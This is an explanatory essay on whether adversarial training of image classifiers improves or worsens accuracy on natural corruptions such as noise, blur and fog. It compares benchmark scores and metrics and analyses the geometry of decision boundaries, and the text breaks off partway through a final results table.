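# Does Adversarial Training Help or Hurt Robustness to Natural Corruptions?

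## Two kinds of robustness and how each is trained and tested

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within a set limit, to increase the model's error as much as it can, and the model then learns from the altered input. Researchers devised the method to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. Natural corruptions, also called common corruptions, are unintended damage to an image, such as sensor noise, poor focus, fog and JPEG compression artefacts. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training also makes models more robust to these corruptions.

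A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks can still do worse than an ordinary one on some natural corruptions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) later compared it with an ordinarily trained network on corrupted test images, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. On images with shot noise, the grain caused by the discrete nature of light, the adversarially trained network was right 82.8% of the time and the ordinary one 59.3%. On foggy images, the adversarially trained network was right 72.7% of the time and the ordinary one 90.4%. The gap was wider in the thickest fog, where the adversarially trained network scored 44.2% and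 the ordinary one 76.6%.

Part of the loss on fog is a general loss of accuracy. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports 96.3% accuracy on unaltered test images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. That gap is 9 points, but the average gap on fog is nearly 18, so adversarial training also has a harmful effect specific to fog, even though it helps with noise.

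### The error set, and two questions about it

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness from a single object, the error set $E$: all the points in the space of possible images that the classifier gets wrong. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $q$ the distribution that results from corrupting them at random, say with a certain amount of Gaussian noise. Corruption robustness is the chance that a random corrupted image falls outside the error set:

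$$P_{x\sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,].$$

Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image has no error nearby:

$$P_{x\sim p}\,[\,d(x,E) > \varepsilon\,],$$

where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from the image $x$ to the closest point of the error set, and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Both definitions assume that the alteration leaves the correct label as it was. A frog in fog is still a frog.

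Corruption robustness is an average-case measure of how much of the corrupted distribution falls in the error set, while adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure of how close the error set comes to the original input. If a classifier correctly labels 999 out of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, its corruption score on that photograph is almost perfect. But the photograph still counts as a failure of adversarial robustness if even one misclassified point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, however unlikely random noise is to land there.

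Conversely, a classifier may have no errors within $\varepsilon$ of a photograph and still misclassify every foggy version of it, because fog changes the image by much more than $\varepsilon$. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured the ℓ2 norm (straight-line length) of the change that each CIFAR-10 corruption makes and found it was about ten times the budget of 0.1 that they used in training. The definitions alone therefore give no reason to expect adversarial training to help with fog or blur, and any link has to come from the shape of real networks' error sets.

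Robustness to corruptions is also easier to measure than robustness to attacks. For corruptions, testers run the model on a fixed set of damaged images and average the accuracy. Measuring robustness to attacks exactly would require checking every permitted change to every image, which is computationally intractable even for small networks. Testers instead run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly, so the result is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. *RobustBench*, a 2021 benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack, a suite that runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It left one defence with 18.5% accuracy, but rerunning just one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points lowered that to 7.4%.

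Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. *AR2* (2025), which proposes a method for repairing image classifiers against corruptions, still presents them as separate types of robustness, with adversarial training as a prominent defence against adversarial attacks and data augmentation as a remedy for corruptions.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from the right label. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside that average:

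$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the distribution of images and labels. $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the perturbation set, meaning all the changes the adversary may choose from. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model against that attack.

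Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value in the current image $x^t$, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then brings the result back into the permitted region around the original image. The procedure is called descent, even though it raises the loss, because it is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. After several such steps, the training algorithm updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, as it would for an ordinary training image.

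This last step needs justification because the worst-case change itself shifts as the parameters change. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient taken at the worst-case point still gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from many random starting points ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that much worse points are at least hard to find by following gradients.

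The usual perturbation set for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ ball with a budget of 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of those numbers. This budget lets the adversary change every number in the image at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. In training, Mądry and colleagues started each attack from a random point inside this ball and took seven steps of 2 levels each. Their model had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a stronger, 20-step attack. Better defences have appeared since 2017, but the fog and noise figures above come from this model, as does much of the early evidence on corruptions.

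### The corruption test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the tests that nearly all later work uses. ImageNet-C consists of algorithmically corrupted validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C does the same with the CIFAR-10 test images. There are 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, from barely visible to severe enough to ruin the image, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

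These corruptions are simulated, and small choices in how they are made can greatly affect scores. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images against the most severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can barely tell the two sets apart. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files hold uncompressed arrays. Papers also differ in which 15 corruptions they count. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both report CIFAR-10-C with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Papers may also use different metrics, either plain average accuracy or the mean corruption error, which weighs each corruption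 against a baseline model.

Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on the test corruptions, and should say so plainly if they do. They may train on other distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, so training on the test corruptions makes the results misleading. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) illustrates how much training on a corruption can raise accuracy on it. Without blurred images in training, accuracy on strongly blurred test images was only about 20%. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised it above 80%.

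Training on one type of corruption does not necessarily improve robustness to others. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on Gaussian blur improved accuracy on new blurred images but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones, and fine-tuning on noise barely improved accuracy on blurred ones. Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, the study used preset blur and noise, without searching for the changes that would hurt the model most. Its results therefore concern data augmentation and are not direct evidence about training with the min-max objective.

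### Gaussian augmentation as the comparison

If adversarial training helps with corruptions, the adversary may deserve no credit: perhaps any disturbance of the training images would do. The standard check is Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write its objective in a form that, in the notation above, becomes

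$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\; E_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

with pixel values clipped to their valid range. An average over random changes has replaced the maximum over permitted ones, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, does the job of the budget. It is also much cheaper, since drawing noise requires no gradients.

Ford and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10-C. They drew a noise level between 0 and 0.1 for each image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

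| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

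Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training have nearly the same averages, but their results differ by type of corruption. Gaussian augmentation did better on noise, and adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Both lost heavily on fog and contrast, so the cause of that loss isn't specific to adversarial training. Yin and colleagues trace it to spatial frequency, meaning whether a corruption alters fine detail or broad patches of the image.

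Gaussian augmentation is an awkward baseline for two reasons. First, Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so training on it breaks the benchmark's rule. Kireev and colleagues point out that dropping Gaussian noise from the score would not fix this, because training on it also helps with the other noises. Second, the results depend on how the noise is added. Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of each batch of training images, tuned its strength, and beat almost every earlier defence on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, a widely used network. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues got 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images by adding noise to every training image and 85.0% by adding it to half of them. Whether an adversarially trained model beats the baseline can therefore depend on how carefully the baseline was set up.

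### What "adversarial training helps" can mean

In 2020 Rusak and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions. Some of that disagreement arises because the question is ambiguous.

"Adversarial training helps" can mean that training with an adversary, at whatever perturbation budget works best, improves accuracy on corrupted images, whether or not the finished model can withstand a serious attack. It can also mean that models that do withstand attacks at the standard budget classify corrupted images more accurately than ordinary models.

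Adversarial training can improve robustness to corruptions at a budget too small to offer much protection against the standard attack. Kireev and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had mostly tested publicly available attack-resistant models without adjusting the budget. Rusak and colleagues had done so on ImageNet and found severe drops on several corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models over a range of budgets, a budget around 1/255 clearly improved robustness to corruptions, while 8/255 made it slightly worse than ordinary training did.

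Adversarial logit pairing, an older method, separates the two kinds of robustness even more sharply. It is a variant of adversarial training that also pushes the model towards similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. Other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found that a model fine-tuned with it changed its predictions about 40% less often than the original model when images underwent small everyday disturbances, such as slight blur or a shift in brightness. They measured the stability of predictions rather than accuracy on heavily corrupted images.

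RobustBench's public leaderboard offers some support for the claim about attack-resistant models. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 73.5% on corruptions, and three models that it labels as trained for robustness at 8/255 score between 76.4% and 82.8%. However, those three use a much larger network than the ordinary model, and the best two also had extra training data. It is impossible to tell how much of their advantage comes from adversarial training without a comparison that holds the network and the data fixed.

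## How the choice of score changes the answer

Even with the network and data held fixed, a comparison can give two answers, depending on how researchers combine the results on 15 corruptions into one number. Yin and colleagues used two scores to summarize the same test results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 80.9%, but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108.

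### The scores

Let $A_0$ be a model's clean accuracy and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The matching error rates are $E_0 = 1 - A_0$ and $E_{c,s} = 1 - A_{c,s}$, and a superscript $B$ marks the errors of a baseline model. With $C$ corruptions and five severities, average corruption accuracy is

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{5C}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}.$$

The mCE divides the model's error on each corruption by the baseline's error on it, and then averages the ratios:

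$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{B}_{c,s}}.$$

Papers usually multiply this score by 100, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's error by a baseline network's error because some corruptions are harder than others. Their baseline was AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Yin and colleagues used their own ordinary network as the baseline, so that network scores exactly 100.

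Relative mCE does the same with the rise in error over clean error:

$$\text{Relative mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_s \left(E_{c,s}-E_0\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{B}_{c,s}-E^{B}_0\right)}.$$

Two simpler scores also compare a model with itself: the drop $A_0 - \bar A$ and the ratio $\bar A / A_0$. Effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced, instead compares the model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy:

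$$\rho = \bar A - \beta(A_0).$$

Here $\beta(A_0)$ is the accuracy on the altered test set that a trend line, fitted to many ordinary models, predicts from clean accuracy.

All but the last of these can be calculated from Yin and colleagues' published accuracies. The right-hand column below adds a useless classifier that labels every image a frog. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images is a frog, so this classifier's accuracy is 10% under every corruption.

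| Score | Ordinary | Adversarial | Always "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 87.3 | 10.0 |
| Average corruption accuracy (%) | 77.3 | 80.9 | 10.0 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 536 |
| Relative mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| Drop, in points (lower is better) | 19.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Ratio (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Depending on the row, adversarial training makes the model somewhat better, somewhat worse or more than twice as good.

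### Why average accuracy and mCE disagree

The disagreement comes from two corruptions on which the ordinary network makes few errors.

| Corruption | Ordinary error (%) | Adversarial error (%) | Ratio of errors | Ratio of rises over clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 27.4 | 2.73 | 2.32 |
| Contrast | 17.8 | 23.0 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 17.3 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
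| Glass blur | 43.2 | 19.8 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

On glass blur, adversarial training reduces error by 23 points and lowers the ratio by 0.54. On brightness, it adds only 8 points of error but raises the ratio by 1.55. The mean ratio over the 13 corruptions other than brightness and fog is 0.84, a clear advantage for adversarial training.

Some of this comes from averaging ratios. On any corruption, the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's can fall at most 1 below the baseline's own value, when the model makes no errors, but there is no such limit on how far it can rise. The mCE therefore tends to favour whichever model serves as the baseline. If the adversarially trained network is the baseline, the ordinary network's mCE is about 120, so each network scores worse when the other is the baseline. A geometric mean of the ratios avoids this problem and gives 0.93, which favours adversarial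 training.

The choice of baseline can decide which model scores better. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which is true if the aim is only to put the corruptions on a common scale. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C, which are fairly even, from 56% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise. With those errors as the baseline, a point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. In Yin and colleagues' version, it counts nine times as much. Dividing Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C errors by AlexNet's ImageNet-C errors puts adversarial training ahead by about 4 points of mCE, though this mixes two datasets and is only an illustration.

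Retraining the ordinary network can also change the ratio. Yin and colleagues report the same scores for the adversarially trained model that Ford and colleagues had published, but different scores for the ordinary network. On contrast, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network had an error of 7.8% and Yin and colleagues' had 17.8%, so the same adversarially trained model has a contrast ratio of 2.95 against the first and 1.30 against the second.

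Papers that report mCE don't all use the same baseline. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline with 100% error and 19 corruptions, which makes its mCE a plain average error rate. By that formula, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network does better than their other network, with 19.1 against 22.7. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate physical quantities from faulty sensors, replaces AlexNet with a naive predictor so that differences in difficulty between failures stay visible in the score. This has much the same effect as the 100% baseline. The closest equivalent on CIFAR-10 is a classifier that always answers "frog", which has 90% error on every corruption, so dividing by its error leaves the ranking by average accuracy unchanged.

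### The list of corruptions is also a weighting

The average depends on which corruptions it includes. Yin and colleagues' list has two that are not among the standard 15, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and adversarial training gains 11 points on the first and 9 on the second. Without these two, its lead in average accuracy falls from 3.7 points to 2.6, and its mCE worsens from 108 to 115.

The effect of adversarial training can disappear when the list of corruptions changes. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks on five groups of ImageNet classes and scored them by the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. The mean ratio was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for each of four adversarially trained networks. Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness and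 robustness to common perturbations are independent.

In Laugros and colleagues' individual results, adversarial robustness and robustness to other distortions don't look independent. In the network trained against PGD attacks, the ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness. These changes, along with smaller ones on other distortions, happened to cancel out in the mean. Laugros and colleagues kept only one noise and one blur because training on one kind of noise or blur also protected networks against the others. They also included rotations, translations and flips. ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs, and with that many, the mean would have favoured adversarial training. A list is appropriate for a particular system only if it resembles the distortions that system will meet.

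### What the drop flatters

Relative mCE is meant to account for the possibility that an accurate model scores well on corrupted images just because it scores well on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, while relative mCE rose slightly, to 105. They took this to mean that years of progress in network design had made classifiers more accurate without reducing how much accuracy they lose when images are corrupted.

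Adversarial training raises the opposite concern because it lowers clean accuracy, which can by itself shrink the drop between clean and corrupted accuracy. The drop shrinks from 19.0 points to 6.3, but 9.0 points of that 12.7-point improvement come from lower accuracy on clean images and only 3.7 from higher accuracy on corrupted ones. The always-"frog" classifier is the extreme case. Its accuracy is the same on clean and corrupted images, so its drop, ratio and relative mCE are all perfect.

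Real models can also rank differently depending on whether the score is the share of clean performance they keep under corruption or their performance on the corrupted images. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares medical image classifiers under common corruptions. ABMIL kept the highest share of its clean performance, 96%, but its clean score was weaker on most datasets. ZACH-ViT kept 92% and ranked first on the corrupted images. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, describes the ratio of corrupted to clean performance as "independent of absolute performance", which seems to conflict with its own finding that the ratio rises linearly with absolute accuracy.

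Subtracting chance helps with the extreme case. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which tests language models on corrupted text, reports the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\mathrm{pert}} - c}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\mathrm{pert}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{clean}}$ are the scores on corrupted and clean inputs and $c$ is the score from guessing. For the always-"frog" classifier this is zero divided by zero, so it no longer gets a perfect score. For Yin and colleagues' two networks it makes little difference: $R$ is 78 for the ordinary one and 92 for the adversarially trained one. The correction deals with models near chance, and a network with 87% clean accuracy is nowhere near it.

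### Whether to correct for lost clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues use an example to argue for correcting for clean accuracy. One model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the altered one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but they would call the first more robust. They treat clean accuracy as a confounder because it affects the altered score but has nothing to do with how the model handles the alteration. This seems right for someone studying mechanisms. The adversarially trained network's error is 12.8% on clean images and 13.0% on brightened ones. Brightening adds almost no error, so the network's bad brightness ratio in the mCE comes almost entirely from lost clean accuracy. Fog remains the exception, because the network loses much more accuracy on foggy images than on clean ones.

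The two scores lead to the same conclusion for nine of the 15 corruptions in the table. On eight, including all the noises, the adversarially trained network has both the lower error and the smaller rise in error. On fog it is worse by both measures. On the other six (brightness, contrast, snow, elastic distortion, defocus blur and motion blur), it makes more errors than the ordinary network but loses less from its own clean accuracy, so whether adversarial training "hurts" depends on whether the score corrects for clean accuracy.

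Someone choosing a model to deploy has less reason to correct for clean accuracy, because a wrong answer affects users whether or not the model would also have been wrong on the clean image. The choice depends on how often corrupted images turn up. If a fraction $p$ of a system's images are corrupted in the benchmark's proportions, expected accuracy is $(1-p)A_0 + p\bar A$, where $A_0$ is clean accuracy and $\bar A$ is average accuracy on corrupted images. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one only when $p$ exceeds about 71%, and few cameras produce that many corrupted images. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget helps at a much lower rate of corruption. The best ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model of Kireev and colleagues has 93.6% clean accuracy and 83.4% corruption accuracy, against 95.1% and 74.6% with ordinary training, so it is more accurate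 overall once about 15% of images are corrupted.

In practice, deployers and researchers don't divide this neatly. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, chose the plain drop because, they write, industry generally estimates robustness that way. They add that it can only be used to compare models with similar clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues' two models differ by 9 points in clean accuracy, so by that standard the plain drop can't be used to compare them.

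Effective robustness compares a model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy, so the always-"frog" classifier gains nothing unless ordinary models at 10% clean accuracy do worse still. But the measure needs a reliable trend line, and for corruptions the line is least reliable where adversarial training helps most. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) fitted such lines for hundreds of CIFAR-10 models. After rescaling both axes, clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on fog and 94% on brightness, but only 44% on Gaussian noise. The usual noise is independent from pixel to pixel. When they replaced it with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images, the figure rose to 93%. With ordinary Gaussian noise, models of equal clean accuracy can differ widely, so "better than expected" has no firm meaning. Miller and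 colleagues found straighter trends on ImageNet-C, so the measure is more reliable there.

A model can also have a positive $\rho$ and be less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the altered test set, and say both should be positive. Adversarially trained ImageNet models did not meet both conditions on a test that uses the worst frame from a short video clip. Their $\rho$ averaged +6.7 points, but among ResNet-50 models the average change in accuracy was −8.5 points.

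Several proposals from 2026 report more than one score. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports clean error, error under the worst fault and the degradation between them, and compares each robustness method with the same forecasting model trained without it. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, also reports the largest drop across all its corruptions, since a mean can hide rare but severe failures. Adversarial training does well by that standard in Yin and colleagues' table, where impulse noise is the worst case for both networks and accuracy on it is 68.8% with adversarial training and 54.3% without.

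Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that papers on attack-resistant models should report how much clean accuracy these models lose relative to ordinary ones. Across 186 models, the average gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Bunzel reports this gap alongside adversarial accuracy instead of combining the two into one score, arguing that the trade-off is two-dimensional.

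## Why resistance to small attacks should carry over to random noise

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training lowered the error on every type of noise, whichever score was used. Ford and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect this. They argued that a network's errors on noisy images and its adversarial examples belong to the same set of misclassified images, so training that pushes this set away from clean images should reduce both. The argument is exact if the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, is flat. It applies to real networks only to the extent that their boundaries are close to flat.

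### The flat case

When we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ pixel values in a clean image $x_0$, each value contributes $\sigma^2$ on average to the squared length of the noise. When $n$ is large, the length is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and hardly varies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise has a typical length of 5.54, and its length is almost always between 5.3 and 5.8. The noisy copies therefore lie near the surface of a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ around the clean image.

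Now suppose the boundary is a plane at distance $d$ from $x_0$, with every point beyond it an error. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

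$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the error rate is 1% under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Typical noise is 5.54 long, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change about 24 times shorter. In three dimensions, the same noise would be only about 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the error. The gap arises in high dimensions because most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre.

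This is why Ford and colleagues thought adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knows how networks perform in noise. By the same formula, if adversarial training doubles the distance from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate in the same noise should fall from 1% to about two in a million.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the answer, provided the boundary curves little enough. They measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For fully random noise on CIFAR-10, the proof requires that radius to be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Because this condition is so strict, whether the result applies to real networks must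 mostly be settled by experiment.

### What survives if the boundary is not flat

Without flatness, the distance to the nearest error can be unrelated to the error rate in noise. For example, a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the image but occupy so little space that random noise would almost never land in it.

Ford and colleagues also used a result that needs no assumption about the boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $\mu$ be the error rate on noisy copies of an image, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If $\mu$ is below one half, then for any classifier

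$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when the error set is everything on one side of a plane. The proof starts from the inequality's general form, which bounds the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the error set:

$$P_{x\sim q}\,[\,d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\,] \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*$ the left side is one half. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives $0 \ge \Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon^*/\sigma$, which rearranges to the bound.

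So a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ means that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance for a given error rate, so increasing that distance further requires a lower error rate in noise. The required rate falls quickly as the distance grows. At $\sigma = 0.6$, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had proved a similar bound for an artificial dataset of points on a sphere, linking a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error.

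The inequality guarantees that a model makes few errors in noise if it is robust to attacks that start from noisy images. Standard adversarial training defends against attacks that start from clean images, so for models trained this way, the argument still has to assume that the decision boundary is approximately flat.

### How flat the boundaries of trained networks are

To test the flat-boundary formula, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which the network misclassified each test image 1% of the time, and the distance from that image to the nearest error PGD could find. If the boundary is flat, the distance is 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary and Gaussian-augmented networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance was close to the predicted value.

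Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both increased the distance to the nearest error and the noise level that the network could tolerate. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while Gaussian augmentation increased noise tolerance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. The benefit of adversarial training therefore carries over to noise only partly, because some of the added distance brings no matching gain in noise tolerance.

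In the test of the isoperimetric bound, the attacks started from noisy copies of each image, and all five networks came close to the bound. Adversarial training could therefore improve robustness around noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, and Ford and colleagues found that it did lower that rate.

Individual images fit the flat-boundary formula less closely. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. Two-dimensional pictures of the boundary can also mislead. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows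 cross-sections of one network's boundary near an image that range from flat to strongly curved, depending on the directions chosen.

Measurements over many directions are better evidence. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the attacker to a random subset of directions and measured how much farther away the nearest error became. If the boundary is flat, an attacker limited to a hundredth of the dimensions should have to go ten times as far to reach an error. Across four ordinary networks, the average distance was only 4 to 10% longer than that prediction.

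Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They looked for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary comes closest to an image and found that its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. This is evidence against thin spikes being the usual source of adversarial examples. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, with a large change in curvature along the directions an attacker would choose and a smaller one along random directions, which matter more for noise. The smaller change along random directions helps explain why the flat-boundary formula works fairly well even for ordinary networks.

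MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is an exception. In Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$, an adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate, while an ordinary one was 96.9% accurate. When random pixels turned black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. MNIST pixels are mostly near black or white, and the adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold them, treating pixels above some brightness as white and the rest as black. Thresholding cancels small changes to every pixel but not large changes to some of them. Ford and colleagues attribute the failure to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

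### Tests on noise since 2019

A larger comparison supports the prediction for CIFAR-10. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 in several ways and measured how often each version still classified an image correctly after random noise was added, counting only images it had classified correctly without noise. Counting only those images favours adversarial training, because its clean accuracy was 83.8%, against 94.9% for ordinary training and 93.3% for training on Gaussian noise. Multiplying each result by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise, shown in the lower half of the table.

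| Gaussian noise level | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers that survive noise (%)** | | | | |
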